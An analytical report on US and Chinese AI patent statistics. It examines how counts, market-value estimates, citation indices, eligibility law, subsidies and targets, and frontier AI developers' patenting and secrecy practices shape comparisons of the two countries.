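The Association of American Universities (AAU) reports that inventors in China received the most "international patents" in AI, but this does not show that they lead in foreign filing. The label comes from NCSES's *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026). According to Roberge, who prepared the data, these families come from close to 100 patent offices and include inventions protected in only one country. An invention patented only in China can therefore count as "international" for NCSES, but not for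 WIPO. The NCSES figure is another measure of volume and adds no evidence about quality.

### What investors think a patent is worth

In 2017, the economist Leonid Kogan and three colleagues published a method for estimating the monetary value of patents. It uses the abnormal return, which is the change in a company's share price in a short period around the date of a patent grant, minus the change in the market as a whole.

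Suppose a company worth $50 billion receives 20 patents on the same day, and its shares rise by 0.5% while the market rises by 0.3%. The abnormal return is 0.2%, which is $100 million, or $5 million per patent. Share prices move for many other reasons, so an estimate for any one patent is very noisy, and the method is more useful for averages over thousands of patents.

Fang and colleagues took existing estimates of the market value of American patents and applied the same method to companies listed in China. AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both countries and in all seven AI fields. Fang and colleagues reasoned that investors should pay little attention to Chinese AI patents if companies filed them only to collect subsidies, so the higher value suggests that companies had other reasons to file. In the United States the premium was largest in machine learning, planning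 and language processing. In China it was largest in language processing, knowledge processing and computer vision.

This is evidence against the view that subsidies explain everything about Chinese AI patents, but it is less decisive than it looks. Shareholders would also welcome a patent that brought the company a grant or a tax break, so a rise in the share price could reflect the value of the invention, the value of the reward, or both. However, rewards could explain the AI premium only if they were larger for AI patents than for others, or if investors expected them to be.

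A bigger concern is that some of the premium may reflect the size of the companies that file AI patents, not the quality of the patents. The method multiplies a percentage by the company's market value, so the same percentage gain produces a far larger dollar figure at a giant company than at a small one. AI patents in both countries are concentrated among large technology companies, and Fang and colleagues compare simple averages. A comparison of AI and non-AI patents within the same company would be more convincing.

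The levels are also hard to compare across countries. Fang and colleagues report American values in 1982 dollars and Chinese values in 1990 yuan, and they attribute the higher American level to differences in market size and company valuations. In the text, they describe the Chinese estimates as based on returns around a patent's grant, but in the note to their chart they describe them as based on returns around its publication, which can be a different event.

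The method's largest gap is that it leaves out universities and unlisted companies, which have no share price. It covers most of the leading American patent owners but only a minority of the leading Chinese ones. Of the ten organisations with the most Chinese AI patents in Fang and colleagues' ranking, five are universities and two, Huawei and the parent company of State Grid, are unlisted. Only Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba remain. The American top ten consists entirely of large corporations, nearly all of them listed.

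Two summaries of this research make claims that the share-price data cannot support. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, extends the premium to patents held by Chinese universities. Fang and colleagues suggest in a column about their work that the result holds for "non-market institutions".

### Do private companies use state-sector patents?

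For universities and state-owned enterprises, Fang and colleagues return to citations. Private companies have to make a profit, so if they build on patents from the state sector, those patents probably contain something useful. The researchers divided each owner type's share of private companies' citations by its share of patents, then scaled the results to add up to 1. China has three types of owner, so each would score one third if private companies had no preference.

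For AI patents, private Chinese companies scored 0.467 for other private companies, 0.321 for state-owned enterprises, and 0.212 for universities and research institutes. Fang and colleagues add the last two scores to get 0.533 and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private companies. SCCEI repeats the comparison.

The conclusion does not follow, because the scores already adjust for how many patents each group owns. The score for the state sector as a whole should therefore be an average of the two groups' scores, not their sum. That average must lie between 0.212 and 0.321, well below private companies' score of 0.467 for citing each other. Even the sum, 0.533, is lower than the 0.667 expected if private companies had no preference. Per patent owned, private companies cite state-owned enterprises about two thirds as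 often as they cite each other, and they cite universities just under half as often.

These figures are still some evidence that state-sector patents have value. Private companies cite the patents of state-owned enterprises relatively more in AI than in other fields, and they would be unlikely to cite worthless patents. But examiners add citations too, so even this result is only indirect evidence of use.

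The same table undermines the contrast that Fang and colleagues draw with the United States, where they describe universities as an "ivory tower" with little connection to industry. American universities do overwhelmingly cite other universities, with a score of 0.898 out of 1. But American companies score 0.475 for university patents and 0.525 for company patents, so they cite university patents about 90% as often as company ones, a much higher rate than among private companies in China.

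### Who relies on whom

Stanford HAI reports that American filings cite Chinese patents frequently, while Chinese filings cite American patents far less. Fang and colleagues, however, find that Chinese AI inventors rely more heavily on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work. Both can be true, because Stanford HAI describes the flow of citations and Fang and colleagues measure preference.

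Their index of relative citation propensity is

p = (f / F) ÷ (d / D)

where f is the number of citations that a country's AI patents make to the other country's patents in a given year, and d is the number they make to patents from their own country. F and D are the numbers of foreign and domestic patents, in all fields, granted before that year. A value of 1 means that inventors cite a foreign patent as readily as a domestic one. Below 1, they favour domestic patents.

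Suppose that in one year the citations are as follows:

| Citing patents | To US patents | To Chinese patents |
|---|---|---|
| US AI patents | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Chinese AI patents | 400 | 600 |

Suppose also that there are 7.5 million earlier American patents and 4.5 million earlier Chinese ones, roughly the totals in Fang and colleagues' data at the start of 2023. The citations in this example are invented.

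American patents cite Chinese ones 1,000 times and Chinese patents cite American ones 400 times, which fits Stanford HAI's description. But the index is (400 / 7.5) ÷ (600 / 4.5) = 0.40 for China and (1,000 / 4.5) ÷ (9,000 / 7.5) = 0.19 for the United States. Chinese inventors are about twice as willing to cite the other country's patents, as Fang and colleagues find.

The comparison with domestic citations causes this reversal. American patents have long reference lists, so they contain many citations of every kind, including to Chinese patents. Dividing foreign citations by domestic ones removes most of the effect of list length, though some may remain if the extra references on a long list are more likely to be domestic than the rest. In the example, the adjustment for the number of patents works against the reversal. There are more American patents available to cite, so the adjustment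 makes China's reliance on them look smaller. Without it, the two values would be 0.67 and 0.11, a gap of six to one instead of two to one.

Differences in citation rules could therefore account for the whole disagreement. Whether they actually do is uncertain, because Stanford HAI gives no numbers for the flows between the two countries and Fang and colleagues present their index only as a chart. Several other differences could contribute:

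- Stanford HAI looks at citations received by AI patents. Fang and colleagues look at citations made by AI patents, including those to patents outside AI.
- Stanford HAI uses the PATSTAT database and Fang and colleagues use Google Patents. If PATSTAT is missing many of the references in Chinese patents, the flow from China to the United States would look too small. Roberge notes that the quality of PATSTAT's data varies by patent office.
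- Stanford HAI counts patent families, while Fang and colleagues count every grant.

Both sources also sort patents by office, not by inventor, so "Chinese AI inventors" includes foreign companies with Chinese patents. Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest owners of Chinese language-processing patents in Fang and colleagues' ranking. When Microsoft's Chinese patents cite its earlier American ones, the index counts this as Chinese reliance on the United States, although Microsoft is only building on its own work. Chinese companies with American patents create the same problem in the other direction. Sorting the citations by the inventors' location would show how much this matters.

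The index is still a better guide to dependence than raw citation flows, which mostly reflect how many references each patent office collects. Chinese AI patents also cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. Each comparison is between patents from the same office, so differences in citation rules between the countries are unlikely to explain the results. The imbalance is greatest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

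Fang and colleagues also find that cross-border citation has intensified in both directions since 2005, which they see as evidence against technological decoupling. A 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, the source of their index, found that links between the two countries had weakened in recent years. Fang and colleagues point out that this study covered many mature industries, where trade barriers may have had more effect. But their index also rises outside AI, so the mix of industries cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies.

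Fang and colleagues infer in their column that tighter American restrictions would hurt Chinese AI more than American AI, but citations alone do not establish this. Chinese engineers can keep reading and citing published patents whatever the export rules are. Restrictions would matter where a citation reflects some other connection, such as collaboration with American researchers or access to American chips, and patent records rarely show which citations do.

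## Laws, subsidies and targets: why inventors file

The number of AI patents in a country depends on what its law lets inventors patent and on what they gain by filing. American and Chinese law exclude much the same things, so eligibility explains little of China's lead, and rewards for filing explain more. Chinese local governments paid people to file for about two decades, and a patent could also help a company qualify for a lower tax rate or help an academic get promoted.

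### What American law excludes

Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. The courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The exclusion of abstract ideas matters most for AI, because an algorithm on its own looks a lot like one.

In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down patents on using a computer as a middleman to make sure both sides of a financial trade could pay. It applied a two-step test, in which a court first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If so, the court asks whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept", meaning something more than an instruction to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer.

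In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patent cases applied this test to machine learning. Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes television stations show in each area. The court held them invalid because they applied generic machine learning to new data without improving the machine learning itself. Recentive argued that its models kept retraining as the data changed, but the court answered that this is how machine learning normally works. The USPTO had granted these patents, so a count of grants includes some that a court would hold invalid if they were challenged.

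An improved training method is more likely to be eligible for a US patent. In September 2025, a USPTO appeals panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, threw out an eligibility rejection of a DeepMind application in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The invention trains one model on a series of tasks while preserving its ability to do the earlier ones. The panel reasoned that the method improved how the model itself worked. A separate rejection for obviousness stood. The USPTO made the decision binding on its examiners in November and updated their manual in December. In August it had reminded them not to label a step a "mental process" if no human mind could practically perform it.

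These changes should help AI applications get past examiners, but they do not bind the courts. AI inventions still face eligibility challenges under section 101, according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*. If American AI grants rise over the next few years, part of the increase may come from the new guidance rather than more invention.

### What Chinese law excludes

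CNIPA's eligibility test also has two steps, according to the law firm AFD China. The examiner first asks whether the claim is merely a rule or method for mental activity, such as a bare formula. If not, the examiner asks whether it is a "technical solution", meaning one that uses technical means to solve a technical problem. As in the United States, an AI system cannot be the inventor.

CNIPA added AI examples to its revised patent examination guidelines, effective 1 January 2026 (China IP Law Update, *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination*, 2025). In one example, a neural network counts ships in images, but an earlier document already described counting fruit on trees in the same way. Under the guidelines, the ship counter lacks inventiveness because a new object in the images does not change how the model learns. In another,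 a model that grades scrap steel passes because its inventors adapted the network to the task.

Both countries therefore tend to reject patent claims that apply an old model to new data, but for different reasons. An American court may call such a claim an abstract idea, while a Chinese examiner may accept it as eligible and then find it obvious.

Under the Chinese guidelines, examiners must also refuse inventions that break the law or offend public morals. One example is a driverless car that would use pedestrians' age and sex to decide whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. American examiners apply no comparable moral test in practice. Refusing a patent does not stop anyone from building such a car.

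Fang and colleagues found that AI made up almost the same share of patenting in the United States and China in 2023. This suggests that section 101 isn't blocking a large share of American AI patents, since that would make the American share smaller. The check is rough, because American inventors may do more AI work relative to everything else, which would hide the effect. Still, China's lead is as large in patents overall as it is in AI, and section 101 hardly matters in many other fields.

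### What else a patent brings its owner

Chinese local governments began subsidising patents in 1999, and nearly every province soon had a programme. Some paid the filing fees and others paid a reward when CNIPA granted the patent. An applicant could sometimes collect from more than one level of government.

Officials also wanted more patents because they had targets to meet. The national five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 set a target of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people, and the next plan raised it to 12. Local governments turned such goals into local targets. In its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications* (2021), CNIPA complained that some of them "blindly pursue quantitative indicators" and banned local governments from assigning filing quotas to companies and patent agencies.

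The tax benefit can be worth far more than a filing subsidy. A company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise under the InnoCom programme pays corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. With taxable profits of 10 million yuan, it saves 1 million yuan a year. Under rules issued in 2016, assessors score applicants out of 100, with up to 30 points for intellectual property. A company needs more than 70 points to pass, so one with no intellectual property cannot qualify.

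Universities and hospitals have used patent counts when awarding professional titles, which affect an employee's rank and pay. An academic could therefore benefit from a patent that no company ever used.

The United States offers much less of this. The USPTO cuts most fees by 60% for small applicants and 80% for the smallest, but both groups still pay the rest. The federal research tax credit depends on what a company spends on research, not on how many patents it gets.

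### Why a rewarded count is a worse measure

A measure tends to become less informative once people are rewarded for raising it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. With patents, the mechanism is simple. An inventor files if

v + s > c

where v is the value of the right to exclude others, s is the reward for filing and c is the cost. Without a reward, every filing is evidence that the inventor thought the right was worth more than its cost.

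Suppose a company has five inventions, with exclusive rights worth 0, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 30,000 yuan, and each patent costs 8,000 yuan. Without a reward, it files two. With a reward of 4,000 yuan per patent it files three, and with 9,000 yuan it files all five, including the worthless one, though it has done no more research.

The tax benefit works differently because it depends on reaching a threshold. A company one patent short would pay 100,000 yuan for an otherwise worthless patent if qualifying would save it a million yuan in tax.

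Patent counts are more reliable for comparing companies that face the same rewards for filing, such as two companies in the same Chinese city. The one with more patents may well do more research. Chinese and American companies face different rewards, so counts that are useful within China can still exaggerate its lead over the United States.

### How much subsidies added

The best-known study of these subsidies, *Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015), matched patent records to an industrial survey of large and medium-sized Chinese companies. It found that patent counts were still informative, because they rose with research spending and financial output, but that subsidy programmes inflated them by more than 30%.

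An increase of 30% means that 30 of every 130 patents, or 23%, would not exist without the subsidy. Removing that share from China's AI patent grants in 2023 would leave it with 2.9 times as many as the United States, instead of 3.8 times. This is only an illustration, because the estimate predates the AI boom and leaves out universities and small companies. Still, subsidies would have had to nearly quadruple Chinese AI patenting to explain the whole lead.

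The form of the subsidy affected what companies filed. Dang and Motohashi (2013), in an earlier version of *Patent statistics*, found that subsidizing filing fees encouraged low-quality applications, which lowered the share that succeeded. Rewards for granted patents raised the success rate but led to patents with narrower claims. An applicant who is paid when a patent is granted has little reason to argue for a broad claim, since examiners approve narrow ones more readily.

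Wu, Lin and Wu reached a more favourable result in *China's Patent Subsidy Policy and its Impacts on Invention and Patent Quality*. Using Chinese provincial data from 1995 to 2010, they found that subsidies improved the technological quality of patents but had no significant effect on their economic quality. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Early subsidies could have persuaded capable inventors to file for the first time while also attracting weak applications from companies that already knew the system, and provincial averages would hide much of that difference. The data also end well before most Chinese AI patenting took place.

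*Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that the InnoCom programme appeared to raise the number of patents but lower their quality. This was partly because companies could buy patents to qualify for the subsidy. Ineligible companies produced low-quality patents to sell to eligible ones, which also bought good patents from owners who would have made better use of them.

*Losses from Trade* and a related paper, *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies*, each use an economic model to estimate these costs. The second paper estimates that InnoCom reduced the average value of a patent by 321 yuan and total patent revenue by 530 million yuan a year, or about 42%. These figures imply that all the patents in the model earned only about 1.3 billion yuan a year before the subsidy, which seems very low for a country of China's size, so the direction of the effect is more believable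 than the 42% estimate.

Much more public money goes to research itself. Local officials controlled 580 billion yuan of research subsidies in 2020, 64.3% of the government total, according to SCCEI's *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China*. That brief is based on a study first released as a working paper, *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation*, by Fang, Lerner and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that counted AI patents. The study examined what happened after an anti-corruption campaign began in 2012 and after local officials in charge of innovation programmes left their posts. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies more exposed to an event with the change among those less exposed. This helps to remove the effect of nationwide trends.

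After these events, a company's record of efficient innovation mattered more for winning subsidies, and its corruption-related spending mattered less. Subsidies also became significantly associated with later innovation, which they had not been before. The study does not measure the effect of paying for patents, but it suggests that the same subsidy budget can produce quite different results depending on how officials allocate it.

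### The end of subsidies

CNIPA ordered an end to patent subsidies on 27 January 2021, two weeks after the USPTO published a report on non-market factors in Chinese filings, as China IP Law Update notes. The timing may be a coincidence. *CNIPA's Notice on Cancelling Patent Subsidies*, a post on the specialist blog China IPR, argues that the order built on earlier Chinese efforts.

CNIPA's notice told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June 2021. They could still subsidise granted invention patents, including foreign ones, but all levels of government together could cover no more than half of the official fees. Filing a worthless patent just for the subsidy was therefore no longer profitable, because the applicant had to pay at least half of the fees. Local governments then had to phase out these subsidies before 2025, by at least 25 percentage points a year,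 according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

The notice also targeted what CNIPA calls abnormal applications, which do not aim to protect an invention. These include applications far beyond the applicant's research capacity and designs that use a complicated structure to do something simple. *关于规范专利申请行为的通知* (2025), a notice from Guangdong University of Finance and Economics to its staff, relays a later list that includes inventions a computer has mostly generated at random. Offenders can lose fee reductions for five years and may have to repay subsidies. Local patent offices must also report offenders to the science authorities so that they cannot use the applications to gain high-tech status.

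CNIPA identified about 815,000 abnormal applications in 2021, according to National Law Review's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Issues Notice* (2022). In 2024 it investigated 597,000, about a tenth of all applications, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). The decline may reflect better behaviour by applicants or less thorough checks. Abnormal applications continued for at least three years after the filing subsidies ended, and CNIPA promised another crackdown in January 2026, as National Law Review reported.

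Local practice in 2026 is mixed. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *深圳市2026年知识产权领域专项资金核准制项目申报指南* (2026) lists nine support schemes in the southern technology hub, none of which pays companies for filing a patent or having one granted. The city pays 2 million yuan to winners of the top national patent prize and refunds smaller companies up to 5% of what they pay universities for patents.

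Yueyang, a city in Hunan province, drafted rules that look more like the old system. The draft in the Yueyang Administration for Market Regulation's *关于向社会公开征求对《岳阳市知识产权强市战略专项资金管理办法(征求意见稿)》意见的通知* (2026) would pay 10,000 yuan to each of the ten organisations that add the most high-value patents in a year, and half as much to the next ten. It would also pay up to 10,000 yuan for a patent granted abroad. The sums are small, but the first payment rewards the number of patents, and CNIPA had told cities to end subsidies like the second before 2025.

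Patent counts have also remained a factor in other decisions. In June 2025 CNIPA said that they must not be the main condition for recognising companies, reviewing projects or awarding professional titles, according to CCTV's *497万、8.4万、11.6万……专利审查从"统一节奏"向"精准供给"转变* (2025). More than four years after the original notice, CNIPA was also still pressing universities, hospitals and companies to change internal rules that rewarded quantity.

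Chinese companies' patent filings fell after the government withdrew the subsidies, according to Managing IP's *Data*. The subsidies may have inflated the total, but the crackdown on abnormal applications could also explain the drop.

Generative AI patenting in China, by contrast, boomed. Given the usual delay before publication, most of the Chinese patent families published in 2025 date from 2023 or later, about two years after the ban on filing subsidies took effect. Unless local governments ignored the ban on a large scale, those subsidies cannot explain the boom. Rewards for granted patents, which were legal until the end of 2024, may have contributed, as may incentives tied to tax status and promotion.

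### The target for high-value patents

China still sets patent targets, but it has changed which patents it counts. Its plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed for 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people, and the country reached 16, according to Xinhua's *Chinese mainland reaches 2.29 mln high-value invention patents in IP quality pursuit* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, set a new target of more than 22 by 2030 in its July 2026 plan for intellectual property, translated into Japanese by the trade agency JETRO as *知識財産権の保護及び活用に関する第15次5カ年計画* (2026). Meeting that target would take about 800,000 more high-value patents, plus replacements for any that expire.

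Under the State Council's definition, a patent in force is high-value if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it belongs to a strategic emerging industry;
- it has a counterpart patent abroad;
- its owner has kept it in force for more than ten years;
- it has won a national science or patent award.

An ordinary Chinese AI patent can count as high-value from the day CNIPA grants it, because the industry condition depends only on a patent's subject and AI is one of the strategic emerging industries. The foreign-patent and ten-year renewal conditions cost the owner money, and the award condition requires a favourable judgement from experts. More than 70% of high-value patents come from strategic emerging industries, according to People's Daily's *从16件到大于22件* (2026).

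Most of the progress towards the last target came from growth in the total number of patents. High-value patents per 10,000 people rose from 6.3 in 2020 to 16 in 2025, while their share of all Chinese invention patents in force rose only from 40.2% to 43.1%. If the share had stayed the same, the rate would still have reached about 15 per 10,000 people and passed the target of 12.

A CNIPA official told People's Daily that the target steers resources towards key industries. It may do that well, but it also gives applicants a reason to present borderline inventions as AI. Doing so would inflate any count that identifies AI patents by their wording.

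### Did the targets build research capacity?

Defenders of the targets can argue that the early patents were weak because companies and universities first had to hire patent staff, and engineers had to learn what others had already invented. More than 1,200 universities and research institutes now assess whether an invention is worth patenting before they file, according to People's Daily. Shandong University, for example, bases this assessment mainly on commercial prospects.

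Official figures on use have improved too. The share of Chinese companies' invention patents in industrial use rose from 44.9% in 2020 to 53.3% in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *China becomes first country to surpass 5 million valid invention patents*. China's income from licensing intellectual property abroad reached 49.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 44.3% from a year earlier. Neither figure is specific to AI, but the market-value premium on Chinese AI patents also suggests that many of them have commercial value.

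These gains are evidence of capacity, but they only weakly support the claim that patent targets created it. Chinese spending on research grew enormously in the same years and would have produced more useful patents even without targets. Licensing income may also become a less reliable measure, because the State Council's plan now includes a target for total trade in intellectual property fees.

If some provinces cut their subsidies faster than others, researchers could use the phase-out to separate the two effects. They could compare changes in patents, research spending and sales of new products between provinces that cut early and those that cut late. If only patents fell faster in the early group, the subsidies had mostly paid for filings that reflected no additional research. If research spending and sales also fell faster there, the subsidies had probably supported real work.

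## The filing records of the companies that build leading models

The number of patent applications a company files is a poor measure of its AI capability. A few of the biggest filers build the best models, but most do not, and several leading developers barely file at all.

The table compares AI patent applications and notable models from 2025. The model counts come from Stanford HAI and the application counts from IFI CLAIMS, except for Alibaba's, which comes from *IFI CLAIMS* (2026), a press release from Digital Science, IFI's parent company. The last column gives WIPO's count of generative AI patent families published from 2014 to 2025.

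| Company | Notable models, 2025 | US AI applications, 2025 | Worldwide AI applications, 2025 | Generative AI families, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 27 | 35 | none given |
| Google | 12 | 671 | 1,672 | 1,083 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 4 | none given | 805 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 8 | none given |
| xAI | 5 | 0 | 0 | none given |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 0 | 0 | none given |
| Nvidia | 2 | 401 | none given | 497 |
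| Baidu | 1 | none given | none given | 1,902 |
| Samsung | 0 or 1 | 682 | 2,162 | 777 |
| Microsoft | 0 or 1 | 585 | none given | 865 |
| Huawei | 0 or 1 | none given | 1,822 | 472 |
| Tencent | 0 or 1 | none given | none given | 2,702 |

Stanford HAI lists only 20 organisations, and the last five have one model each, so a company not on the list had at most one model.

Only Google and Alibaba have both many notable models and a large patent portfolio. Google filed 25 times as many US applications as OpenAI but had fewer notable models. Microsoft filed 22 times as many as OpenAI and had at most one notable model.

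The table has too few companies to establish a trend in either direction, and a single correlation would be misleading. Across the nine companies with a US figure, the rank correlation between models and applications is about −0.26, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). But the table includes only companies that lead on one measure or the other, and leaving out those that are low on both pushes the correlation down. Among the top six rows alone, it is 0.87. The differences in scale between companies, such as Google and OpenAI, are more informative.

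Patents take years to appear, so filings should arguably be compared with a longer record of models. Microsoft does better in Stanford HAI's totals for 2014 to 2025, with 42 notable models, against 191 for Google and 59 for OpenAI. Alibaba has 25, and Baidu and Anthropic have 13 each. Tencent has ten at most, although it owns more generative AI patent families than any other company in the table.

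### Hidden filings and hand-picked models

Both halves of the comparison have weaknesses. Because patent applications are published after a delay, IFI CLAIMS's 2025 figures must consist largely of applications that build on earlier ones or that a patent office published early. A complete count for 2025 won't be possible until mid-2027.

Some US patent applications stay unpublished until the USPTO grants the patent. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by a patent-services company, lists 26 granted US patents that OpenAI filed itself. Sixteen carry the code B1, which the USPTO uses when it did not publish the application before the grant.

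The delay affects every company, though, and OpenAI would need more than 640 unpublished US applications just to match the number Google has already made public.

The number of notable models is also a rough measure of capability. Epoch AI's researchers choose the models by hand, and a company that releases many variants can have a higher count than one that releases a few stronger models. OpenAI had 19 notable models and Anthropic had seven, but this does not show that OpenAI's models were better.

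OpenAI's patent total is uncertain, though every count is far below Google's. IFI CLAIMS counts 35 applications worldwide in 2025 alone, while WIPO puts the company's entire holdings at 35 filings in late 2025. WIPO's figure was probably out of date, because *A Comparative Analysis of DeepSeek and OpenAI* (Lu, Ma and Zhao, 2025) had already found 35 published applications, in 21 families, by February of that year. PatentVest counts 69 families in July 2026, but 20 of those came from two acquired companies, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. PatentVest also counts American, European and international filings for the same invention as separate families, and estimates that there are only about 35 distinct inventions.

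### Alibaba's four applications

Alibaba's figure of four covers only the United States, but IPWatchdog repeats it without saying so. This makes Alibaba appear to avoid patents, although it was sixth in WIPO's 2024 ranking of generative AI applicants, with 571 patent families published by the end of 2023. WIPO's later total of 805 implies that Alibaba published another 234 in the next two years. Its financial affiliate, Ant Group, has a further 353.

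Chinese companies file mostly at home. By the end of 2024, Baidu had filed slightly more than 27,000 AI applications worldwide, 22,000 of them in China, according to China Daily. A count of American and other foreign applications would therefore miss about four fifths of its filings. If Alibaba's pattern is similar, the US column is a very poor measure of how much it patents.

### DeepSeek's patents under another name

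Companies connected to DeepSeek hold patents, so IFI CLAIMS's statement that DeepSeek holds none on its technology is true only if one ignores those companies. GreyB's *Deepseek Patents* (2025) lists 14 Chinese patents and applications, three of them granted, under an affiliate whose name literally translates that of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues count 17 published applications in 14 families. Liang (2025), in *Is DeepSeek's intellectual property protection sufficient to counter potential risks?*, searched more of the founder's companies and found 19 applications going back to 2019, seven of them granted.

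DeepSeek has also filed in its own name. On 2 April 2025, TechNode's *DeepSeek files patent for smarter more efficient AI data collection* (2025) described an application for a web crawler, a program that downloads pages to use as training data. The crawler rates the quality of the pages it already has, predicts which undiscovered links are worth following, and avoids overloading websites. TechNode reports that DeepSeek filed the application that day, but applications are usually published well after they are filed, so DeepSeek had probably filed it much earlier. IFI CLAIMS could therefore be right that DeepSeek filed nothing in 2025 but wrong that it has no filings at all.

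Nineteen applications are still very few for a developer of DeepSeek's standing, and the corrected figure hardly changes the comparison with Tencent or Baidu. But the correction shows that searching for a famous company's name can miss its whole portfolio.

PatentVest finds about 17 patent families in Anthropic's name but concludes that Anthropic filed only one of them itself. It acquired nearly all the others, the oldest of which came from IBM and predate Anthropic's founding in 2021. This fits poorly with the seven US applications that IFI CLAIMS reports for Anthropic for 2025. The counts may differ because several of the seven are continuations of the same invention, which would belong to a single family.

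### What developers patent

Most of the patents that OpenAI filed itself cover product features. One is for inserting text into the middle of a document, using the words on both sides of the gap. Another is for a model that writes a program, runs it in an isolated environment, and uses the error message to try again until the program works. A third covers reusing the computation for a repeated block of text, and includes the 50% discount that customers receive for it.

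The agent patents are more elaborate. In one application, a transparent window sits over the user's other programs and sends a screenshot to a model, which replies with an action such as a click. A smaller model checks whether the click would land on the intended button. A separate safety layer checks the first model's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. OpenAI has also sought patents on a content-moderation model, a tool for removing personal information and an automatic check of customers' custom chatbots against its policies. Patent records therefore disclose some safety engineering, but PatentVest finds nothing on alignment methods, which are ways to train a model to behave as its developer intends.

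Patent filings seem to follow the product schedule. OpenAI applied for a patent on its writing tool Canvas three days before the launch, and four of its video patents date from the day before it announced its video model Sora. There is little sign here that a race for patents sets the pace of releases.

PatentVest explains the portfolio by saying that OpenAI patents what competitors can see and keeps the rest secret. This fits most of the patents, but not all. OpenAI also has patents on training a speech-recognition model with about 680,000 hours of audio, and on a pre-training method for embeddings, the lists of numbers that let a search engine compare meanings. Customers cannot see either process. PatentVest also relies mainly on the descriptions in the patents, which are usually broader than the claims that define OpenAI's legal rights.

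Other developers fit the rule even less well. DeepSeek's affiliates patented ways to schedule jobs on a computing cluster, move data between chips and resume interrupted training, all of which happen inside a data centre. Google files heavily on neural networks themselves. A large company can afford to patent inventions that it may never enforce, and a Chinese company may need some patents to qualify for the lower tax rate. Whether that was High-Flyer's motive is unknown.

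### What they keep secret

Training data, training methods and, at many companies, model weights are more valuable than most of these features. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface that lets customers send requests without receiving the weights.

A patent is a poor way to protect a training method, partly because the technology changes so quickly. Anthropic's patent on a model that operates software has a priority date of 20 March 2024. Anthropic launched the product that October and received the patent on 12 August 2025, about 17 months after the priority date. That is quick for a patent, but OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025.

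Suppose a training method saves its inventor $10 million a month until rivals discover it independently after a year, and the method becomes obsolete after two years. Keeping it secret is then worth $120 million. If the inventor applies for a patent, the application becomes public after 18 months, and the patent office might grant it after 30. By then the method is obsolete, so the right to exclude rivals is worth nothing. If the rivals had been slower, they could have learned the method from the published application at month 18.

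A patent is more worthwhile if the method stays useful for ten years, but the owner would still struggle to prove that a rival had used it. This difficulty is probably the strongest reason to prefer secrecy, because it applies even to methods that last.

Elon Musk objects to patents more generally. He once told the television host Jay Leno that "patents are for the weak", and IFI CLAIMS found no patents at xAI.

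DeepSeek combines patenting, secrecy and publishing. It patents some of its infrastructure and releases its models' weights, but withholds the full training data, the training code and details of its experiments, according to Liang. It has no patents on its best-known technical advances, which include an attention mechanism that needs less memory and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. DeepSeek described these in public papers, so others may use them but can no longer patent them.

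Liang, who works at a Chinese intellectual-property firm, considers this portfolio underdeveloped and argues that patent numbers directly reflect a company's research strength. DeepSeek itself is a good counterexample to the claim about research strength. Liang's narrower argument, that a patent would still apply after rivals reconstructed a secret method, is more persuasive. Rivals are getting better at reconstructing such methods, as the AI company Hugging Face set out to do with DeepSeek's R1 model.

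One of Stanford HAI's examples shows how much the data matter. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to removing duplicates and selecting the training data carefully. A developer that found such a method would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Copying a model through its answers

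Secrecy cannot protect everything, because a developer has to show customers its model's answers. Rivals can use these answers for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The copier sends the stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers, and adjusts its own model to reduce

L = −Σ log q(y | x)

where x is a question, y is the recorded answer and q is the probability that the copier's model gives that answer. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total, and one at 50% adds only 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the recorded answers. The copier needs neither the original's weights nor its training data.

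Distillation is an ordinary technique when a company applies it to its own models. OpenAI has a US patent application on using a slow, elaborate search assistant to produce examples for a small, fast one. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data improperly, according to DW's *媒体：微软和OpenAI调查DeepSeek是否以不正当手段获取数据* (2025).

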